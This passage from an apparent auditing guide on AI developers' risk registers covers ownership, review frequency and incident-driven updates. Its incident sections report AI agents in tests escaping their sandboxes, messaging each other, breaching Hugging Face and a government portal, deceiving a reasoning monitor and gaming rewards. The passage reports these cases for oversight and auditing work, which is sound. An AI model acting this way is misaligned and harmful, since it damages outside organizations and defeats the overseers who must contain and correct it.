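| Convert the yearly chance to a longer period | 0.1% a year is about 2% over 20 years | Managers dismissed a risk because they looked at one year |
| Add up the catastrophic entries | Ten separate entries at 0.1% make about 1% a year | The company has a limit for each entry but none for the total |
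| Translate the fall from inherent to residual risk | A fall from 20 to 15 | The controls can't account for the reduction |

In the last row, severity is 5, so a fall from 20 to 15 means that likelihood dropped from rank 4 to rank 3. The score fell by only a quarter, but on the developer's scale the yearly chance fell from 30% to 10%, so the developer is claiming that its controls prevent two out of three such events. The auditor can compare this claim with the evidence, such as the share of attacks that the classifiers stopped in testing. If the classifiers stopped only a third of them and the developer has no other new control, the residual score is too low.

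The auditor should also check the inputs, for example by having two specialists who haven't seen the existing scores each rate ten entries, including every catastrophic one. Ball and Watt found that ratings vary widely, so some disagreement is normal and doesn't prove that anyone was careless. But if one specialist rates an entry's likelihood as 1 and the other as 4, and the register gives it a 1 with high confidence, the confidence rating is wrong.

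The auditor should also recalculate the severity of each catastrophic entry with harm to people included, to catch the mistake that BP's team made at Macondo. Rank 5, the top of the scale, has no upper limit, so an event costing $100 billion and one that killed most of humanity would both have a severity of 5 on this developer's register. The auditor should ask the developer to record the two in different terms.

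If nobody knows how likely an event is, the auditor should leave its likelihood field blank rather than invent a number. The auditor should then calculate how likely the event would have to be to outrank the entries above it, and ask the specialists whether they can rule out a likelihood that high.

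## Who owns each entry and how often it is reviewed

A risk's score stays accurate only if someone keeps checking it against new evidence, and that person must also act if the risk grows. Even when a register names someone for every entry, that person may only run one of the controls or record changes. For a catastrophic risk, the named person may not have the authority to take the necessary action.

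### Three jobs behind one name

The illustrative register from Gomez and colleagues includes the theft of model weights by a state, an entry that requires people to do three different jobs.

| Role | Answers for | Example for weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and what to do if it isn't | An executive who can delay moving a model to a less secure data centre |
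| Control owner | Whether one control works | The engineer who manages access permissions |
| Register editor | Whether the entry is clear, dated and in the right format | An analyst in the risk team |

If the register names the engineer as the risk owner, the engineer will tell the company a lot about access permissions, but a thief could still bribe a contractor even if those permissions work perfectly. If it names the analyst, the analyst will keep the entry tidy, but nobody will decide whether the risk is acceptable.

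### Authority to stop work

An ordinary system often has an obvious owner, because one team builds it, runs it and can switch it off. A catastrophic risk usually involves several teams and sometimes other companies. The best response may be to stop training a model or withdraw a product, which a safety specialist rarely has the authority to order.

If a company required every risk owner to have the power to stop work, the chief executive would own nearly all the catastrophic entries, and someone with 30 entries can't know much about any of them. A compromise is to let a specialist own each entry, with limited power to stop work. For example, the specialist could pause the work for 48 hours, and only the chief executive could lift the pause early, in writing.

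OpenAI has introduced a rule of this kind for alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, so the whole process should take about an hour at most.

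The rule covers training and tests in which the more capable models use tools. It gives teams authority over a sudden alarm, but an owner needs more authority than that for a risk that grows over several months. An auditor would also want to know which of the three teams must act if the other two hesitate.

### Theft of model weights

The head of security is the natural owner of this entry, but the controls extend well beyond one department. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to strengthen security with 16 kinds of control, including software updates, checks on suppliers and sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices. It also planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes. A council can settle disputes between departments, but somebody still has to notice problems and report them to it.

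Control owners can also do everything the company asks of them and leave a large risk uncovered. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders under a state's influence, from the security standard it then applied. It argued that people were more likely to misuse the model for weapons by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. That may have been right, but the security team could still meet the standard in full while a state stole the weights through an employee. Only someone responsible for the risk of theft as a whole would have had a reason to keep that possibility on the register.

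The current policy treats theft mainly as a route to other harms. Theft appears in the recommendations for both grades of chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. If a register used the same headings, theft would be part of three entries, and each owner could assume that another was handling it.

Anthropic recommends that developers of AI that can automate research limit even their chief executives' ability to bypass the rules on using the model. A head of security who reports to the chief executive could hardly enforce that alone, so the theft entry needs a single senior owner who can delay a transfer of weights and go directly to the board. The entry also needs a list of the people who run each control.

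### Harm from competition between developers

The risk from competition is harder to assign to an owner because much of it lies outside the company. Anthropic describes it as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

Suppose a register gives "harm from competition" to the head of policy. This person can lobby governments and talk to other developers but can't slow down a rival, or even the company's own next release. It would be better to split the entry in two:

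- "Competitors' conduct increases catastrophic risk." The head of policy can own this one, with responsibility for watching competitors and arguing for common rules. The entry should say that the company can't control the outcome.
- "We shorten our safety work to keep up with a competitor." This needs an owner who can postpone a release and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. An auditor can compare the planned and actual number of testing days before each launch.

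A frontier safety framework may not cover either entry. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited tracking to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Competition would probably fail the measurability criterion, but a register can still list it.

Anthropic assigns some of the responsibility. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The company also promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy doesn't name anyone to watch for these circumstances, although the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how the policy applies.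 A company could easily overlook its own lead if nobody were assigned to gather the evidence.

### What developers publish about responsibility

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive both approve Risk Reports. The officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts and makes sure the Responsible Scaling Policy has enough resources. But version 3.4 of the policy doesn't name an owner for each threat.

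When Stelling and colleagues studied an earlier version for SaferAI, they couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. The current officer still does some of both, approving deployments and receiving reports that the company has broken its policy. To reduce this conflict, the company lets staff report to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. A board member must receive any report about the officer's own conduct.

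OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open which decisions get this extra scrutiny. These bodies judge a model at a particular stage, but a risk owner has to follow one risk through all the stages and between them.

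For other developers, the available comparisons cover frameworks from 2025, which the companies may have revised since. Stelling and colleagues found that only one of twelve companies, Microsoft, explicitly designated risk owners. The Future of Life Institute also credited xAI with doing this, but Stelling and colleagues considered xAI's details sparse. G42 listed the posts that made up its risk committee. Meta gave the final decision to "a leadership team" without making clear who was on it. None of this shows whether the companies' internal registers have owners.

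Several developers have publicly committed to schedules for models, reports or policies, but none of the intervals in the table applies to reviewing the entries in a register.

| Developer | Commitment | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months; outside check of procedures about once a year; internal review "regularly" | July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Evaluates models again at least every six months | 2025 |
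| G42 | Reports test results to its governance board at least every six months | 2025 |
| Naver | Evaluates models every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Updates its framework at least once a year | September 2025 |

Most of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study did not commit to evaluating models at regular intervals. Even under Anthropic's schedule, readers could be relying on a description that is seven months old, apart from any separate update about a new model. A Risk Report can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later.

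### Annual, quarterly and continuous review

Gomez and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of frequency for AI developers, but they examine audits, which take much more work than register reviews. An owner can reread an entry and check the latest test results in an hour or two, while an audit can take several weeks of interviews, document requests and testing.

Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits the professional baseline for high-risk areas. Annual audits suit governance, such as who approves a release, because governance changes slowly. Audits every three or six months are rare even in dangerous industries, and Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the fastest-changing risks or for the period after a serious failure. Continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time, works best for records such as access logs, but it is expensive to build, and somebody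 has to check the software too.

They treat the audit plan differently. They recommend revising it during the year, for example every quarter, because updating it mainly takes the chief audit executive's time. The same reasoning supports frequent reviews of a register. Continuous monitoring can help the owner of the theft entry notice that an engineer has kept access to the weights for 90 days, but it can't show whether thieves would now choose a different route.

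### How many models a yearly review would miss

Gomez and colleagues report that major models come out about every 110 days. A developer that kept to that pace and reviewed its register once a year would release about three models between reviews.

| Release | Wait for a yearly review | Wait for a quarterly review |
|---|---|---|
| Day 110 | 255 days | 72 days |
| Day 220 | 145 days | 53 days |
| Day 330 | 35 days | 35 days |
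| Average | 145 days | 53 days |

The public releases are only some of the models. If the company also gives its staff a new internal model every 60 days, the yearly review misses six more models, for a total of nine. Employees may also use a public model before its release. If they started using the first one six weeks early, it would be in use for 297 days before anyone reviewed the register.

The models also change a lot in a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, grows by a factor of four to five each year, or about 1.4 to 1.5 each quarter at a steady rate. Staff change too. Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and in a company growing that fast, an owner could move to another team and leave an entry unattended for months.

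The 110-day figure is from 2025 at the latest, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with the developer's own release and deployment logs.

### The cost of frequent review

Suppose a register has 60 entries and each review takes three people two hours, or six hours of work. Reviewing everything once a year takes 360 hours, and doing so every quarter takes 1,440. If 12 of the entries are catastrophic, the company could review those monthly and the other 48 once a year:

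12 × 12 × 6 + 48 × 6 = 1,152 hours

This schedule takes less work than reviewing every entry quarterly, and each catastrophic entry gets three times as many reviews. A new model or an incident should still prompt an extra review.

Very frequent reviews can lower the quality of the work. Anthropic originally required comprehensive model evaluations every three months, but extended the interval to six because teams were putting frequency ahead of thorough testing and better methods. In one case, according to Anthropic, finishing the evaluations three days late improved their quality. Anthropic is explaining why it loosened its own rule, so its account deserves some caution. Evaluating a model is also far more work than reviewing a register entry, so its experience doesn't show that monthly register reviews are too frequent.

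The more likely problem is that owners change an entry's review date without reconsidering the risk. This is harder to spot than an overdue review because the entry looks up to date. Gomez and colleagues call the effect of too many audits "assurance fatigue", and monthly reminders could have a similar effect. One remedy is to require owners to record which evidence they examined and what changed. "No change" is an acceptable answer if the evidence is new.

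### Testing whether ownership and reviews are real

The auditor should interview each owner of a catastrophic entry without the register at hand. A real owner should be able to explain how the harm could happen, which control worries them most, what has changed since the last review and what would make them want to stop the work. They don't need to remember whether the score is 15 or 16. If they keep referring the auditor to the risk team, they are probably not the real owner.

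To test an owner's authority, the auditor asks when the owner last delayed something, who objected and who won. Decisions to block work leave records. In August 2026, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with affected workloads until these met the new safety requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An auditor could check who gave that order and whether anyone got an exemption. If an owner has never stopped anything, the company can run a drill, preferably while the owner is away, to see whether a deputy knows what to do.

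The owner's budget should cover the controls in the entry. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. If an entry relies on such monitoring but its owner has to ask the product team for computing power each month, the product team effectively controls the risk. The auditor should compare what the owner asked for with what they received.

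An auditor can easily find stale entries by comparing saved versions of the register. The auditor lists every entry whose text and score have stayed the same through, say, four reviews, then checks whether the evidence has also stayed the same. Some risks are stable, but if the company has released three models and the entry still cites a test on a model it has since retired, the reviews didn't work.

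Changes in wording are weaker evidence of a real review, because anyone can rephrase a paragraph. A recent date on a whole document can also mislead. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but much of it still dated from 2023 when the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

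Finally, the auditor checks that each closed entry has a dated reason, and that the reason is good enough.

| Stated reason | Is it enough? | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| "We disconnected the model from the laboratory robots" | Yes, if it is still true | Current access permissions |
| "Transferred to the security team" | Only if that team accepted it | An open entry with a new owner |
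| "Risk accepted" | No, because the risk still exists | Who accepted it, and when they will reconsider |
| "No incidents in 12 months" | No, for a rare or unprecedented hazard | Whether the hazard or the controls changed |
| "Owner has left the company" | No | Who took over the work |

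## Whether incidents and test results change the register

Some of the most useful evidence about a risk arrives between scheduled reviews, when something goes wrong or a test gives a surprising result. Someone then has to decide whether the register is still right, and an auditor can check whether they made that decision. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission during tests. Both companies published dated accounts of what they knew and what they changed, so outsiders can follow at least part of the process.

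### What counts as an update

Suppose the laboratory robots fail to sterilize a batch of waste before it leaves the building. Nobody falls ill, because the waste contains only harmless yeast. The company could respond in four ways that matter to an auditor.

| Update | Example | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| New entry | "Untreated waste leaves the laboratory after a power cut", with an owner and controls | A line in the incident log |
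| Changed score | Likelihood rises from 1 to 3, citing the incident | A new score with no evidence behind it |
| Changed control | The waste door stays locked until a sensor confirms sterilization | An email asking staff to be careful |
| Reasoned decision to change nothing | "The disposal site sterilizes all our waste again; we tested this on 8 May" | "No action needed" |

Each update needs a date, a reference to the incident or test result that prompted it, and the name of someone with authority over the entry. A rewritten description counts as a new entry if it requires different evidence, controls or owners.

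Changing a control without changing the register entry is quick, but it may block only one route to the harm. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says its staff found on 5 July that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had taken over an internal service. By the next day, staff had blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet through the same service again. An entry for "models under test look for any way out" would have given its owner a reason to ask about other routes before testing resumed. OpenAI hasn't said whether its register had such an entry.

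### Tracing evidence in both directions

For the forward trace, the auditor lists every incident, near miss, monitoring alert and test result from the past year that could have changed the register. Suppose there are 400, of which 20 were serious. The auditor checks all 20, plus a random 30 of the other 380, and looks for one of the four updates. If six of those 30 led to no recorded decision, the estimate for the whole group is:

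380 × 6/30 = 76

With such a small sample, the true number could easily be from about 30 to 145, and even 30 would justify a finding.

The list of incidents has to include events that staff filed under other categories. OpenAI concluded that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and its July investigation began with an outage of the internal service. An auditor who sampled only "AI safety incidents" could have missed that event.

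Dismissed warnings belong on the list too. In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that its reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns. The flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

In the backward trace, the auditor starts with the entries that changed and looks for the evidence that prompted each change. Scores that fell deserve the most attention. For example, OpenAI might lower a residual score because it has expanded its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that OpenAI had tested the new monitoring system in a simulation of the July incident. The system could have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours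 before they breached Hugging Face.

This is good evidence about a repeat of July, but weaker evidence about a different incident, because the designers knew what they were looking for. Anthropic ran a similar check when it later assessed its own incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but its new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, in which the model had convinced the monitor that its target was simulated. An auditor should look for a result like this in the entry, next to the control it concerns.

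### Measuring the time to update

Time to update is the interval between an event and the change it causes in the register. The auditor should measure it both from the event and from when someone in the company first had evidence of it. Comparing the two shows how much of a delay came from detecting the problem and how much came from acting on what staff already knew.

OpenAI's technical report includes enough dates for a worked example. The measured period starts when an internal team first saw evidence of the hazard, which was models under test communicating and reaching the internet without permission.

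| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | 0 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue | 32 |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over the internal service, and began changing controls | 40 |
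| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and began containing them | 55 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework | 84 |
| Not public | The internal register changed, if it did | Unknown |

The evidence took 40 days to change a control and 84 days to produce a public promise to change the framework. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, so an update within a month of the first warning would have come before it. The update might not have prevented the attack, but the on-call staff in June would have had an entry to compare with the alert.

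Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

Other events in 2026 show delays at different points. Anthropic learned in August of an incident from January, so detection alone took about seven months. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to files on an Australian government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. An auditor can measure a delay in notifying a victim the same way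 as a delay in updating a register, although the two are different steps.

A company that reports its average time to update can mislead its board. Suppose 15 events required an update, and the company made ten of the updates in five days each but never made the rest. The average would be five days because it leaves out the updates that were never made. The report should therefore also list every open case and how long it has been waiting.

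### How people interpret a lucky escape

In June, OpenAI's responders had seen activity only inside the company's research systems. Their reasons for letting the test continue aren't public, but experiments show that people can easily take a near miss as reassurance.

In a 2008 paper, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a fictional manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same poor decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or hit a problem and was saved only by luck. People rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one who failed.

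In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm, with a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. About three quarters of those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of those without this information.

Survival can be real evidence of safety when nobody knows the odds. Suppose an engineer thinks that the chance of an escaped agent harming outsiders is either 40% or 10%, and considers both equally likely. The average is 25%. After three harmless escapes, it should fall to about 17%:

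(0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.9³ × 0.1) / (0.6³ + 0.9³) ≈ 0.17

The rover's drivers didn't have this excuse, because they already knew the odds. The engineer must also count the escapes themselves. If the company expected one escape a year and has just had three in a month, it is on course for 36 a year, and the expected number of harmful escapes has risen from 0.25 a year to about six. The risk score should therefore rise more than twentyfold, but an owner who noticed only that nobody was hurt would lower it.

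In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen. An incident form can therefore include questions about what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again.

Descriptions of the Hugging Face incident differed in a similar way, although it was an actual breach. OpenAI called the agents' behaviour an "outlier scenario" and attributed it to a rare combination of events. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". An owner who accepted OpenAI's description would probably rate a repeat as unlikely. The Australian breach, which OpenAI identified in the same month, is a reason to question that rating.

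Evidence from aviation suggests that organizations learn from some incidents and not others. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that safety improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. The study measured later accidents, not hazard records, so it doesn't show whether airlines updated their records after any of these events.

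Transocean's warnings about its North Sea near miss apparently never reached the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. A count of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that the people exposed to the hazard learned anything.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's public documents covered parts of the hazard before July. The company had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to address the risk of loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also required safeguards during development for models that reached its Critical threshold, whether or not the company planned to release them. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, was rated High, one level below Critical. The other was an internal research model of comparable scale. The framework included models that undermine their safeguards only as a subject for research, and did not set thresholds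 for that risk as it did for cyberattacks.

The hazard was therefore partly described, but the framework's strictest rule on development applied only to models more capable than Sol. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the Preparedness Framework can define catastrophic risk differently, so an auditor would have to compare the internal register with both.

The table shows OpenAI's main public changes after it discovered the breach.

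| Date in 2026 | Change | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | Stopped the cybersecurity test, then all training and use of the research model | Controls |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released | A risk rating |
| 18 August | Announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework, a two-week training pause and stricter monitoring | Controls; possibly the risk list |
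| 26 August | Set out plans for fixed escalation triggers and clearer authority to stop tests | Controls |
| 16 September | Began a process for tracking and disclosing misalignment, with six reports | A new source of evidence |
| 30 October | Reported wider monitoring after an 11-day training pause | Controls |
| 18 November | Described training without live internet access, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) | Controls |

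The fastest change was to a rating. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on test results and expert assessments, announced it a day after reaching it, and then applied extra monitoring to the model. Cybersecurity already had a category, thresholds and prescribed safeguards, so staff knew what a worrying result meant. There was no comparable threshold for the agents' messages in May. New evidence may change a register quickly if it concerns a listed hazard, but hardly at all if it concerns an unlisted one.

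The August announcement could eventually fix this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described it as a rewrite of OpenAI's main security document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says more cautiously that the company will "evolve" the framework to reflect future models and the environments they operate in. The incident will have changed the public risk list if the revision adds a category for models that act without permission during training and tests, with thresholds and someone responsible, but only the controls if the revision just describes the new monitoring and isolation.

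OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* could be more useful to an auditor than another control. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, and the auditor can trace each one to an entry in the risk register. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the sample should also include unpublished cases from the company's new internal process for reporting safety issues, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

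By November, OpenAI was also having its strongest models try to reach the internet and contact agents they should be isolated from. This directly tests the hazard the internal team noticed in May. The auditor would still want to see which register entry the results go to and who decides what to do when a model succeeds.

It's also unclear from outside who maintains the risk list. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the team was disbanded in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. An auditor could find out who maintains the list by asking who edited it in June and who edited it in September.

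### The limits of METR's August report

METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), answers few of these questions. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

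According to the web version by Wijk and colleagues, the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the May warnings and the company's changes after the attack. The report is therefore useful evidence of what an entry should describe, but not of whether OpenAI updated its register.

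METR has since called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. The findings would give an auditor a much better basis for judging a new residual score, but someone would still have to check the register against them.

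### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic already had the general hazard on its public list. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had a row for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and its system cards described milder forms of the behaviour behind the incidents. But its safeguards had a gap. In its 31 August post, the company says its containment and monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations.

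| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did or found | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Began searching its test records, two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Detection |
| 30 July | Disclosed three incidents and called them closer to operational failures | The explanation |
| August | Found a fourth incident, from January | Detection |
| 31 August | Described real-time blocking, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers | Controls |
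| Later assessment | Rated the consequences of known failures as more severe, and described new tests before release | Severity and controls |

The later assessment is the clearest public example of a changed score. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were a known kind of misalignment whose consequences could be more severe than it had thought. In a register, this would justify raising the severity of the existing entry. The decision not to add a new entry would also be a reasoned one, because Anthropic explained that the incidents lacked coordination between agents, goals beyond the assigned task, and attempts to evade oversight.

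An auditor could still disagree with the decision. The risk of a model attacking a real company during a test requires network isolation and rules for outside testers. These differ from the controls for a model that misbehaves while writing code for an employee, so the two risks probably need separate entries. Anthropic may have separated them internally.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. At first it blamed the incidents mainly on a configuration mistake that gave internet access to models that had been told they had none. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately allowed internet access, so a configuration mistake couldn't explain them. By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both an operational failure and two problems with how its models reason and act. The change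 affects who should own the risk, because an engineer who manages test environments can close a network connection but can't retrain a model.

Pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic says it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. It has since added one. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but 30% is still a high rate, and a risk owner who cited only the improvement would leave that out.

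Both developers' investigations point to tasks that a model can't complete within the rules as a risk source that could have its own entry. OpenAI's cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they start. If a register has an entry only for "sandbox failure", its owner may never ask about the tasks.

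When Anthropic publishes its next Risk Report, an auditor could compare its criteria for choosing threat models with those in the previous report. If only the section on safeguards has changed, the incidents probably did not affect how Anthropic looks for risks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the previous report on 14 August, and Anthropic's schedule puts the next between mid-November and mid-February.

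### Learning or embarrassment

In 2026 the companies stopped tests, paused training, searched old records and published unflattering findings. They may have done so because they had learned from the incidents, or because outsiders were watching. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

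The evidence that companies learn from incidents and test results is stronger than the sequence of disclosures suggests. OpenAI changed controls on 5 and 6 July, before anyone outside the company knew of a problem, and its own monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery. Anthropic also acted twice when there had been no public scandal. In February, it reversed three days of a model's training after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

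However, Anthropic described those two steps in its August post, when it had an obvious reason to show it had been careful. Outsiders can't tell how many similar warnings led to no action. OpenAI's changes in early July were also limited to controls, and it made the announcement about its framework only after the incident was public.

Publicity may also help people learn. An executive who has read ten reports of odd agent behaviour may understand the danger only when another company's engineers describe the damage. Both readings predict changes to the register after a public incident, so deciding between them requires cases that never became public.

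Suppose a company had 20 serious events last year, five public and 15 private. The register changed after all five public events but after only three of the private ones. If publicity made no difference, all five public events would be among the eight that led to changes only about 0.4% of the time:

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.004

That would be strong evidence that publicity, or something associated with it, drives the updates. The obvious alternative explanation is severity, since worse events are more likely to become public. To check this, the auditor should have someone who doesn't know which events became public rate the severity of all 20, and then compare events with similar ratings.

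A few internal records would help to explain the pattern.

| Record | Suggests learning | Suggests embarrassment |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the new entry or score | Written before the event became public | Written after a journalist or victim called |
| Reports from staff who saw early signs | Someone with authority answered them | Nobody reopened them until the disclosure |
| Minutes of the meeting that approved the change | People discussed causes and other routes to the harm | People discussed mainly the public statement |
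| The entry six months later | The owner, budget and tests are still in place | The tests have stopped or the owner has left |

For OpenAI, the auditor should start with the internal team's observations in late May. If they led to a register entry before Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, embarrassment over the disclosure can't have prompted that entry. If the entry was first drafted in late July or August, the auditor should ask who read the observations in the meantime and what they decided.
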